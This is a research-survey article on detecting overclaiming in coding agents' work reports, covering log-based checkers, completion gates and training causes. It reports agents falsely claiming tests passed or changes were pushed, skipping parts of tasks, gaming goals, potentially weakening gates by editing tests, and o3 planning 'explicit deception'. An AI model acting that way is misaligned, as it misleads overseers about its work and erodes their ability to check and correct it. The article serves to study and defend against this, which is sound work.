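| Find | The claim needs a run of the test suite. The only commands are text searches, and none calls a test runner, the program that executes tests. |
| Match | There is no run to compare with the claim. |
| Verdict | Undetermined, because the log does not show whether the tests pass. |

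A checker should give a reason with each undetermined verdict. If an agent says it ran the tests but the complete log has no test run, the report is at fault for overclaiming. If part of the log is missing, the agent may have run the tests.

A simple program could easily get this example wrong. If it looked for commands containing the word "test", it would mistake the searches through the test files for test runs. If it looked for the names of common test runners, it could miss tests the agent ran through the project's own script. Even after finding a real run, it would have to confirm that the run covered the whole suite, that nothing failed, and that the agent didn't change the code afterward.

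A missing entry can be enough to contradict an action claim. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample reported "Pushed changes to remote", but its log contained no push and ended with a command that displays the state of the repository. Another reported creating pull request #117, but according to its log, it had only inspected an automated build and read some files. Both claims are false if the logs are complete. A log would be incomplete if, for instance, the agent had used a tool that the harness doesn't record.

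The execution log is enough to check some reported numbers but not others. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that its list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. The log showed six existing task files and four new ones, so the total was ten. In the other study, an agent reported that it had "modified 39 files", but the log showed only a handful of edits and a commit. That number could still be right, because one command can change many files, and nothing in the log confirmed it or ruled it out.

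### When the log is not enough

A checker that can't answer "undetermined" has to guess when the evidence is missing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes an LLM judge that rated 660 customer service conversations from 0 to 100 for signs of failure. It gave 640 of them a score of 100, including all 64 in which the agent had succeeded. Success depended on the final contents of a database, which the conversations didn't show. This was one judge with one prompt, so others may do better, but they would still be unable to see the database contents in these conversations.

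Undetermined cases may also be common. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first coded their 99 validation claims as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and 77 percent were partly supported. They then recoded the claims with only two choices, which made agreement with the judge easier to measure but forced many borderline claims into one category or the other.

Settling such claims requires a new check, such as running the tests. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) presents a system that automates this. LLMs in six roles extract claims, work out what would have to be true for each claim to hold, carry out checks and review the evidence. The system then produces a certificate that lists the evidence and anything still unresolved. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system agreed with the official results more often than the best LLM judge in the comparison.

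A log can contradict an agent's claim without showing that the agent was dishonest. In an example from *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026), the log records a failed test and the agent reports that all tests passed. The report is wrong, but judging whether it was dishonest requires evidence of what the agent had concluded when it wrote the report.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check reports from coding sessions. It receives the complete report and the relevant earlier conversation and tool records. It picks out the report's claims, compares them with the records, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. The researchers guide these checks with the types of error they had found in challenged reports.

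The researchers withheld everything that happened after the report. Otherwise, a user's complaint or the agent's later admission could have given away the answer.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" This baseline could search the records but received no list of error types or required answer format. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 randomly sampled reports. The researchers matched the claims each method flagged as unfaithful to the claims they had labeled by hand, keeping the labels hidden during matching.

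| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision for unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall for unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

The counts in the last two rows were calculated from the paper's percentages. FaithDetector caught 132 more unfaithful claims than the baseline and raised fewer false alarms. One of the claims it caught was the one about "infinite scroll", which was actually a "Load more" button. The baseline found no clear problem with that claim.

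The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector made the difference. The list of error types may have helped, but the baseline's question also didn't ask for a verdict on every claim, so a model could answer it by reporting two problems even if the report contained a third.

One of FaithDetector's false alarms involved `npm install`, which installs a JavaScript project's dependencies. The agent reported that the command had generated `package-lock.json`. According to the log, the file hadn't existed before and the command had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked in the folder afterward. A checker this strict would raise many alarms about routine commands, though looking in the folder would quickly settle each one.

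The scores also depend on labels that may be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels and their matching of accusations to claims may contain the same errors that FaithDetector makes. If the researchers and the detector misread a log entry in the same way, the test counts the mistake as a correct answer.

The test was probably easier than ordinary use as well. It left out claims the researchers couldn't settle, but a team running FaithDetector wouldn't know in advance which claims those were. Recall also covers only the unfaithful claims the researchers listed, so any that both they and FaithDetector missed don't lower the score.

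### A judge that was too lenient

The lenient LLM judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used did far worse than FaithDetector. It found support for 67 percent of the 99 validation claims, while hand coding found support for only 36 percent. Its kappa was 0.185, compared with about 0.86 for FaithDetector (calculated from the counts above), but the two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | FaithDetector | Lenient judge |
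|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Apparently Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers used for their other steps |
| Input | The whole report and the earlier conversation and tool records | Claims and a set of candidate actions from the log |
| Claims tested | 2,356 claims of all kinds | 99 claims that simple rules had not settled |
| Question behind the labels | Do the records contradict the claim, or does it go beyond them? | Does an action in the log support the claim? |
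| Unclear claims | Left out | Forced into "supported" or "unsupported" |
| Labeling | One researcher labeled and another verified | Hand coding without sight of the judge's verdicts |
| Share labeled unfaithful or unsupported | 20.5% | 63.6% |

The questions can produce different labels for the same claim. Suppose an agent corrects a misspelled variable and reports that the error is fixed, but doesn't run the program. Yang and colleagues don't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent didn't test it. An annotator who looks for an action that confirms the fix could reasonably label this claim unsupported.

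The totals also suggest that the second study probably applied a stricter standard. Both studies used sessions from SWE-chat, but even the second study's lenient judge called 35.3 percent of all claims unsupported, compared with the 20.5 percent that Yang and colleagues labeled unfaithful. However, the second study also used an earlier release of the collection.

We therefore can't conclude that a newer model solves the problem, or that claims are easier to check than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. The FaithDetector comparison is better evidence about the effect of method because it used the same model for both procedures. The more structured procedure raised recall from 60 to 87 percent.

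Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich discovered their judge's leniency only because they had labeled some claims by hand. A team that plans to use such a judge should first label some of its own agents' claims by hand, including difficult ones, and see which way the judge errs.

### False alarms when overclaims are rare

FaithDetector's precision of 91 percent applies to a sample in which about one claim in five was unfaithful. Other teams may have far fewer. In Transluce's study, for example, overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in the organization's own sessions. Precision depends on this base rate:

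precision = (unfaithful share × recall) / (unfaithful share × recall + faithful share × false-alarm rate)

FaithDetector's recall was 86.98 percent, and it wrongly flagged 2.24 percent of faithful claims. If both rates stayed the same but only 2 percent of claims were unfaithful, a set of 10,000 claims would contain 200 unfaithful ones, and FaithDetector would catch 174 of them. It would also wrongly flag 220 of the 9,800 faithful claims, so its precision would be 174/394, or about 44 percent.

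| Share of claims that are unfaithful | Caught per 10,000 claims | False alarms per 10,000 claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% (the test sample) | 1,787 | 178 | 91% |
| 10% | 870 | 202 | 81% |
| 5% | 435 | 213 | 67% |
| 2% | 174 | 220 | 44% |

These figures are calculated from the published rates, and Yang and colleagues do not report them. Recall and the false-alarm rate could also differ for other agents and tasks, especially if the remaining overclaims are subtler.

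A precision of 44 percent can still be useful, because a reviewer would examine 394 claims instead of 10,000 and find 174 of the 200 unfaithful ones. However, if false alarms occur independently, an accurate report with six claims has about a 13 percent chance of getting at least one. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flag, but less so if the flag automatically sends the agent back to work.

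### Checking the checker's evidence

Telling a judge to be careful may not be enough. One of Advani's prompts told judges to verify five criteria before deciding whether a task was complete, and they still did little better than chance. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) instead divided the work so that a judge can't rely on unchecked evidence.

SAURON decides whether an agent met a list of criteria. An LLM investigator searches the log and the final state of the agent's environment, then proposes findings, each with the location of its source. A separate verifier opens that location and checks the finding. It uses a program to compare exact values and, for anything that needs interpretation, another LLM call that receives only the finding and the cited passage. SAURON accepts a verdict only if verified findings support it.

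In one example, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replied that it had done so. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt the number.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 2,586 human-labeled criteria from 100 personal-assistant sessions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON identified unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest competing system, which didn't read the log. The gap was wider for criteria about what the agent had done, where SAURON scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90. SAURON cost about $3 per session.

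The researchers also built 637 test pairs, each containing a clean version of a session and a version with a planted fault. SAURON caught 97 percent of the faults and flagged 2 percent of the clean versions. Gandalf and another competing judge did worse than SAURON even when given the full log, so access to the evidence was not enough to match its results.

This is good evidence for checking findings separately, but the tasks did not involve coding, and people had written the criteria in advance, whereas a checker of work reports has to extract the claims itself. SAURON also marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of time or budget. That is a cautious way to grade work, but a report checker that did the same would treat an agent's claim as false just because the check was unfinished.

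### Recording which evidence supports a claim

Finding evidence after the fact is slow, so several systems are designed to record the connections from claims to evidence. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) turn a session's log into a graph of these connections. They tested this with Codex, but it should work with any agent whose harness keeps similar records.

The graph has three layers. An ordinary program creates the lowest by copying messages, tool calls and outputs from the log. An LLM then groups these records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output, and groups the evidence into phases, such as inspecting the code or testing it. The LLM also adds labeled links, including "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim, follow its links to a test run and open the original output.

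In one case, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its closing message, the agent mentioned one passing run. The graph recorded the two runs separately, so a reviewer could see which behavior each had covered.

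LEDGER's "supports" links are an LLM's interpretation and can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and mark parts of the log that their program didn't recognize. They present only two case studies and don't measure how many links are correct or whether the graph helps reviewers find more overclaims.

Another approach is to have the agent name its evidence as it writes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents that do research. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system for questions about images. This TRACER is unrelated to the one that links requirements to code.

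With each sentence of its answer, the model gives a provenance record, which names a tool call, the relevant part of its output, and how that output supports the sentence. The support can be a quotation, a condensed version or an inference. A record is valid only if it passes three checks, each scored 1 or 0:

valid = call exists × evidence is authentic × relation holds

Suppose a coding agent writes "All tests pass" and cites a run with the output "40 passed". The run exists and the quotation is accurate, so the first two scores are 1. But if the run covered only one folder of tests, it doesn't support the claim that all tests pass, so the third score and the product of the three are both 0.

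After training, the provenance records scored 93.61 percent for traceability and had an F1 of 90.5 percent. Only 78.23 percent of the answers were correct, so good sourcing did not guarantee a right answer. These results come from image questions with short answers, whereas a coding session has far more possible evidence to cite.

An agent that names its own evidence could cite a tool call that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) addresses this by having the software that runs each tool create a receipt, a signed record of the call that includes the number of results and key facts from the output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call it never made. A program then compares the model's claims with the receipts in less than 15 milliseconds per response.

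Basu planted six types of error in 1,200 invented responses and left another 600 clean.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Citation of a source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

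The system flagged 4 percent of the clean responses. Basu reports that the system caught 91 percent of the errors overall, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87 percent. The responses were not about coding, and real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

A log or receipt counts as evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. But even an intact record may not support the claim attached to it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks separately whether the record is intact and whether it supports the claim. In the paper's tests, a simple word-overlap rule accepted every unsupported claim designed to resemble its evidence. The same weakness lets a false claim about retries match a file with no retry code.

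## Requiring evidence before work counts as finished

The checks described so far begin after the agent has written its report, when the evidence a checker needs may not exist. A team can instead make producing that evidence part of the job. Developers can build trace links into the code, set up a check that the agent must pass before it stops, or require the agent to name the evidence for each claim in its report.

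### Requirements that the compiler can check

In ReqToCode, Schlathölter turns each requirement into a small piece of code called a Traceable. A program generates the Traceables from the team's requirements tool, and developers refer to them by name in their code and tests. The compiler rejects any reference to a name that doesn't exist, whereas it ignores a wrong requirement number in a comment.

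Schlathölter's example is software that checks sensor readings in a vehicle. One requirement, SWR-102, is to reject readings that are too old.

1. The team approves SWR-102 in its requirements tool.
2. The generator creates a code element, `SWR_102`, containing the requirement's title and status.
3. A developer writes the code that rejects old readings and puts a reference to `SWR_102` inside it. Tests can refer to it too.
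4. The team later decides to move this check to another component and marks SWR-102 as deprecated. The code still builds, but developers see a warning at every reference to `SWR_102`.
5. After a grace period, the generator deletes `SWR_102`. Every remaining reference now causes a build error, so developers have to remove it, point it to another requirement or challenge the deletion.

This stops code from referring to a requirement that no longer exists, but the build doesn't fail when a requirement's content changes. In the same example, someone extends SWR-101 to check a reading's unit as well as its range. The name stays the same, so the old code still compiles. ReqToCode can flag this case because the requirement changed more recently than the code. It also flags code that changed more recently than its requirement, which would include most ordinary bug fixes.

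A reference also doesn't show that the code around it works. The build would succeed even if an agent put `SWR_102` in an empty function and reported that it had implemented the requirement. It would also succeed if the agent deleted the check for old readings together with its reference. A count of references would then show none for SWR-102, but it would show the same if the code existed and someone had forgotten to add the reference.

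Schlathölter acknowledges that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". He reports no measurements and describes using the method only in developing his own tool, Ariadne. If an agent claimed to have implemented SWR-102, the references would at least give a reviewer exact places to look, avoiding an uncertain search to recover the links afterward.

### Keeping links while agents write code

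In *TraceDev*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether maintaining links during development leads to more complete code. Their system divides the work among five agents. The first four, in order, rewrite a use case in a standard form, design the program, write the code, and write and run tests.

The fifth agent, the Validator, maintains a graph of trace links. Each condition and step in the use case, each element of the design, and each code file is a node. An LLM links the use case to the design, and a program that parses the code links the design to the files. The Validator then tells the design or coding agent about any missing links, and that agent tries to repair them. This can happen up to three times.

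An eTour use case for editing a cultural heritage site requires the user's agency to be logged in. ChatDev, an older system of cooperating agents, wrote code that followed the main steps but left out this condition. In TraceDev, the condition has its own node, so a missing link could reveal the omission.

The researchers measured the Validator's contribution by removing it and repeating the test on eTour with DeepSeek-V3.2. An LLM judge found 54.8 percent of the tested behaviors in the full system's code and 39.9 percent in the code written without the Validator. Some of this difference may come from the extra rounds of feedback rather than the links themselves, since removing the Validator removed both. The judge was also the same model that had written the code.

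TraceDev has a larger advantage over other systems, but this is weaker evidence that trace links help, because the systems differ in many other ways. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev's code passed 53.6 percent of the eTour tests, compared with 23.4 percent for ChatDev's.

The links have a weakness similar to ReqToCode's. The program accepts any matching definition or function call as a link, so an empty function with the expected name could probably pass. The graph doesn't include tests either, though running them was essential. When the researchers removed the testing agent, the share of tests passed on eTour fell from 47.2 to 13.9 percent.

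### Checks that run when an agent tries to stop

A completion gate is a check outside the agent that must pass before a task counts as finished. Coding tools let teams build one with a hook, a script or other check that runs automatically at a set point in a session. According to Anthropic, a hook in Claude Code can run when the agent tries to end its turn or marks a task as complete. If the hook runs the test suite and a test fails, it can block that step and send the agent an explanation. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a script in Codex can also keep the agent from stopping, and the reason the script returns becomes the agent's next prompt.

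If a gate keeps the agent from stopping until the whole test suite passes, the claim "all tests pass" will be true even if the agent never ran the tests itself. The gate doesn't check the agent's report, so other claims in it could still be wrong. Claude Code passes the agent's closing message to the hook, so a team could check more of the report by having the hook run a tool such as FaithDetector.

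An agent that is only asked to verify its work can finish without doing so. Codex has a goal mode in which the agent keeps working toward an objective the user sets. In the version described in OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI advises users to name one stopping condition and the commands or artifacts that will prove progress. This gives the agent a clearer standard, but the agent still applies it to its own work.

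Instructions can also disappear during a long session. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, reports that in an early version of goal mode, Codex could lose the instructions to audit the work against the goal when it shortened its conversation history. The agent might then see passing tests and close the goal too soon. A script that runs outside the conversation doesn't depend on the agent remembering it.

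Claude Code's goal feature is somewhere between an instruction and a test of the work. After each turn, a separate model decides whether the user's condition is met, not yet met or impossible. According to Anthropic, this model is given only the conversation and can't run commands or read files. A condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" works if the agent runs those tests and the result appears in the conversation.

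A model reading the conversation might well have accepted the agent's "Done" in a case like the SWE-chat pull request, where the tests passed but the agent pushed its merge to the wrong repository. A script that compared the pull request's latest commit with the agent's would have caught the error.

| Method | What decides whether the work is finished | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, including a Codex goal | The agent doing the work | Whatever the agent chooses to check |
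| Claude Code goal | A separate model | The conversation |
| Agent hook in Claude Code | A second agent | The conversation data passed to it and the project's files |
| Script hook in Claude Code or Codex | A program chosen by the team | Anything the program can run or read |
| Continuous integration | A program on a server | A particular commit |

Anthropic still describes agent hooks as experimental and recommends scripts for production work. As of May 2026, Codex ran only script hooks.

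A project can use continuous integration as a gate by refusing to merge a change until its tests pass. Each result is tied to a known commit, which avoids the version confusion in the "deployed and healthy" case. But the tests usually run after the agent has pushed its work, so the agent may already have reported success.

Unfinished work can still get past a gate. Claude Code lets the agent stop after hooks have sent it back eight times in a row without a tool call in between, so that it doesn't loop forever on a condition it can't meet. An agent that can edit the tests or the gate's script can also weaken the gate, so a team should keep those files out of the agent's reach or have someone review any changes to them.

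The gate's evidence can get lost too. According to GitHub's *hooks reference*, files that a hook writes during a Copilot cloud job disappear when the job ends, so a team that wants to keep a test log has to send it somewhere else.

Neither Anthropic's guide to goals nor OpenAI's guide to hooks gives measurements of how much these features improve the work or reduce overclaims. The TraceDev result without a testing agent is indirect evidence that running tests and sending failures back can greatly improve code. It doesn't show whether the agents' reports became more accurate.

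### Reports that include their evidence

For claims that no gate covers, a team can ask for the evidence in the report. Each claim would name the revision it applies to, the check that the agent ran, the result, and anything that remains unverified. Here is the "deployed and healthy" claim rewritten in this form, with A for the older commit and B for the commit containing the fix:

| Part of the report | Entry |
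|---|---|
| Claim | The production service is healthy, but I have not confirmed that it is running the fix. |
| Revision | The fix is in commit B. The service reports commit A. |
| Check | I requested the production service's health status. |
| Result | Healthy, on commit A. |
| Not verified | Whether the new build has started, and whether the fix works in production. |

Writing down the two revisions makes the problem obvious. The last row gives the agent a place to report a gap, which the fixed answer formats in Guo and colleagues' tests often did not.

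As with signed tool receipts, the harness should supply the revision, command and output wherever possible, so that the agent can't invent them.

### How much a reader can learn from a report

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information agents' reports leave out. Their October study, CTXGAP, used 37 tasks based on GitHub issues. In each task, an agent investigated the problem, fixed it, ran tests and assessed the remaining risks, reporting to the user after each stage.

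An LLM extracted facts from the records of this work and wrote questions about them. The same LLM then answered 4,799 questions using different sources, and a judge gave full, half or no credit for each answer.

| Source available to the reader | Score |
|---|---|
| All the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full execution record | 92.7% |

When the researchers asked the agents the questions directly, the agents scored 93.6 percent, so they could have supplied most of the missing information if somebody had known to ask. In one task on Django, a web framework, an agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain conditions, but its reports did not explain this risk.

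A true report could still score low, because some questions asked for details, such as the names of test scripts, that many users wouldn't need. But on questions that two models both rated relevant to a supervisor, the score was 55.3 percent from the reports and 91.4 percent from the full record. The gap was similar at the end of 30 tasks whose fixes passed hidden tests, with scores of 57.1 percent and 91.9 percent.

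LLMs wrote and answered the questions, so the exact scores depend on which questions those models wrote. A separate set of questions and answers from DeepSeek produced almost the same gap, 39.8 percentage points compared with 40.7.

The reports often mentioned the right event but gave too little detail. Two people examined a sample of the missing information. One estimated that this lack of detail accounted for 55 percent of the gap, and the other estimated 59 percent. In 99 such cases, adding another brief mention made no measurable difference. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by about 19 points more than adding the mention did, or about 14 points more after excluding cases in which the added text closely matched the expected answer. This supports including the check and its result in a report, since readers learn very little from "I tested it".

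### Whether missing facts change what happens next

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the missing facts mattered to a supervisor. They had a model write the next instruction for an agent three times: from the agent's reports alone, with a missing fact added, and with a fact added that the model could already have learned from the reports. The third version served as a control, since any added text might change the instruction.

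Supplying the missing fact changed the model's next instruction in 71.8 percent of cases, while supplying a fact it already had changed the instruction in 52.5 percent. After averaging by task, the difference was 18.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.2 to 28.0). Restoring missing facts therefore affected the next instruction, although the instruction often changed even without new information.

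It is less clear that the new instructions were better. The researchers inspected seven of them, and only one explicitly addressed the restored fact. In a small follow-up, they had agents continue working from the two kinds of instruction. The results differed in only a few cases, which favored the instructions written with the missing facts. But many of the tasks were already solved, so there was little room for the code to improve. The supervisor was itself a model, and a person might have acted on different facts.

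### Delay, false alarms and longer reports

A gate that runs a ten-minute test suite adds half an hour if the agent tries to stop three times. Chen and colleagues report that TraceDev took 385 seconds per eTour use case with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 220 for ChatDev, and they attribute its running time mainly to the Validator. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceDev was slightly faster than ChatDev. A team can limit delays by running quick tests at every stop and the full suite before merging.

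A gate that relied on an LLM judge like those in Jin and Chen's tests would also often raise false alarms, sending an agent back to change working code. A script that checks a commit ID or runs reliable tests is a better choice for automatic refusals. A team can show the judge's doubts to a person instead.

Evidence also takes time to read. Xu and colleagues added different kinds of summaries to agents' reports and measured how well a reader could then answer questions about facts that could not be inferred from the original reports.

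| Summary added to the reports | Median length in characters | Score on missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| Summary focused on commonly missing information, with limited length | 1,461 | 11.0% |
| Summary in a fixed structure | 3,184 | 28.1% |
| Summary focused on commonly missing information, without the limit | 5,694 | 60.2% |

The focused summary recovered far more when it could be long, but people may not read several thousand extra characters after every task. When a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about their original total length, scores on all questions still rose from 67.2 to about 75.5 percent. A practical compromise would be a short report that opens with the result and the main unverified points, and links to the logs for details.

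### Passing the check without doing the work

Agents can also learn what a gate accepts and do only that. For example, a gate that ran the tests from *Building to the Test* would have accepted programs without the library the user had asked for.

The security company Trail of Bits had similar problems when it used Codex goals to look for bugs in open-source software. The company's *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when explicitly asked to read everything. Trail of Bits engineers built a tool, aicov, that records which lines Codex has read and so can expose a false claim to have read every file.

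While auditing zlib, a widely used compression library, Codex kept returning to the same part of the code. When the engineers added a coverage requirement to its goal, it concentrated on coverage and did a poor job of finding bugs.

The engineers got better results by taking coverage out of the goal. Codex first picked the five most promising areas, and the engineers started a separate session to look for bugs in each, plus one session free to explore the rest. They also began asking Codex to look for ways a future agent could meet a goal without doing the intended work, and to close those loopholes before the session started. Trail of Bits describes this as practical experience and didn't run a controlled comparison, so it's unclear how much each change helped.

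## Why agents overclaim and whether training can correct it

Trail of Bits found that an agent can pursue a goal without doing the intended work. Training can create the same problem on a much larger scale. AI companies train coding models partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a test suite, another language model or a person. If the grader gives unfinished work a high score because the model's report makes it look finished, training can make such reports more likely.

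### Possible causes

Suppose a model has done only part of a hard task. A report that claims success earns a reward of 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader notices the gap, which happens with probability p. An honest report of the partial work earns h. On average, overclaiming earns more whenever

1 − p > h

For example, if the grader notices 40 percent of gaps and gives honest partial reports 0.2, overclaiming earns 0.6 on average.

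OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that a model trained for high reward "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, and that OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI has the training records, so it is better placed than outside researchers to diagnose the cause.

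Overclaiming could also arise with a perfect grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, nothing in training separates finishing the work from saying it is finished. In one game, an RL agent learned to run to the right through the level instead of going for the coin it was meant to collect. A coding model could similarly learn to end with a success message, even on tasks it doesn't finish. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. OverclaimBench proposes this explanation alongside the reward explanation and tests neither.

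Some overclaims are probably simple mistakes. An agent can misread a command's output or lose track of its work in a long session. It can also trust another agent too much. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Agents that admit the gap when asked

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether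 it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in RL. The agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a job, where failure was more likely and harder to spot. They also often stopped as their context window filled up, which suggests to him that training may have penalized long sessions.

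This is one researcher's experience with unusually long and difficult tasks, and he is unsure how much of the behavior comes from bad incentives and how much from limited ability. Still, an agent that immediately admits a gap when asked had the information it needed to report that gap. But the question may have prompted it to look again, so the admission doesn't show that it knew about the gap when it wrote the report.

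### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model overclaims because it expects graders to reward success, its behavior should change when that expectation changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on saved versions of o3 from an RL run without safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that the company wants the same thing. They also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model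 that read them there might recognize that it was being tested.

Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
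| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference was also much larger for the late version than for the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report. Separately, OpenAI found that o3 reasoned about grading and oversight more often as this kind of training progressed.

This is good evidence that RL can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects graders to reward, but it doesn't show how many ordinary overclaims have that cause. The researchers planted the beliefs, built the dilemmas, and used versions of o3 without the safety training a released model would get. When they instead measured responses to graders' preferences about coding style, the increase over training was smaller and less certain on a set of ordinary programming exercises.

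### Telling the explanations apart

| Observation | Graders rewarded apparent success | Work and report always coincided in training | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Contain false success reports with high scores | Contain few or no false success reports | Could show either |
| Effect of a new belief about the grader | Reports change, unless overclaiming has become a habit | Little change | Little change |
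| Answer to a direct question about the gap | Often an admission | Often an admission | Often the same mistake |
| Size of the unreported gap | Can be large | Can be large | Usually small, if the agent lost track of a few items |

The last row is evidence against simple forgetfulness as the explanation for overclaiming in OverclaimBench. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

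In Advani's AppWorld runs, most claims of success were false, while every admission of failure was correct. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because unbiased mistakes could produce some of the same pattern. An agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will often keep working and discover the error, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will stop and write its report.

An overclaim alone doesn't show intent to deceive under any of these explanations. Training can strengthen a habit of claiming success even if the model never reasons about graders. Greenblatt suspects that habits and motivated reasoning drive most of what he saw. A model's written reasoning can be better evidence of intent. In one run that Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, the late version of o3 described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

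### Training on tasks that nobody can complete

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. On these tasks, admitting failure earns a high reward, and the grader can easily catch a false claim of success because the designers know the task is impossible.

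OpenAI tested GPT-5 on questions about images after removing the images. GPT-5 still answered confidently 9 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for o3. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8 percent for o3 to 2.1 percent for GPT-5. The improvement was much larger on the test that most resembled the training. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways, so training on infeasible tasks may not explain all of the improvement.

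The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which OpenAI released later, gave misleading reports in 205 of their 219 incomplete reviews, or 93.6 percent. It would be easy to conclude that the training had no effect, but that doesn't follow:

- Nobody tested the same models without the training. They might have made more explicit false claims without it.
- The reviews were feasible. A model may have learned to report a missing file or a broken tool without learning to report that it stopped early.
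- The 93.6 percent leaves out the 81 reviews in which these models touched every file, and training could affect how often that happens.

The models also seem to differ in how their reports mislead. The GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs, compared with 54.6 percent for the other nine models taken together. But they silently left out the gap in 45.2 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for the others. Training that discourages false statements more than omissions might produce this pattern, but the models differ in too many ways to say that training caused it.

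The result does show that OpenAI's training as a whole was not enough to make these models disclose when a review was unfinished. To isolate the effect of training on infeasible tasks, a company would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training included such tasks, then test both on long jobs that can be finished.

### Asking for a separate confession

A model trained with one combined reward may lose points for admitting a problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this. After the model has answered the user, a further instruction asks it for a confession, which has three parts:

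1. The instructions and goals that the answer should have met.
2. An assessment of whether it met each one.
3. Any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

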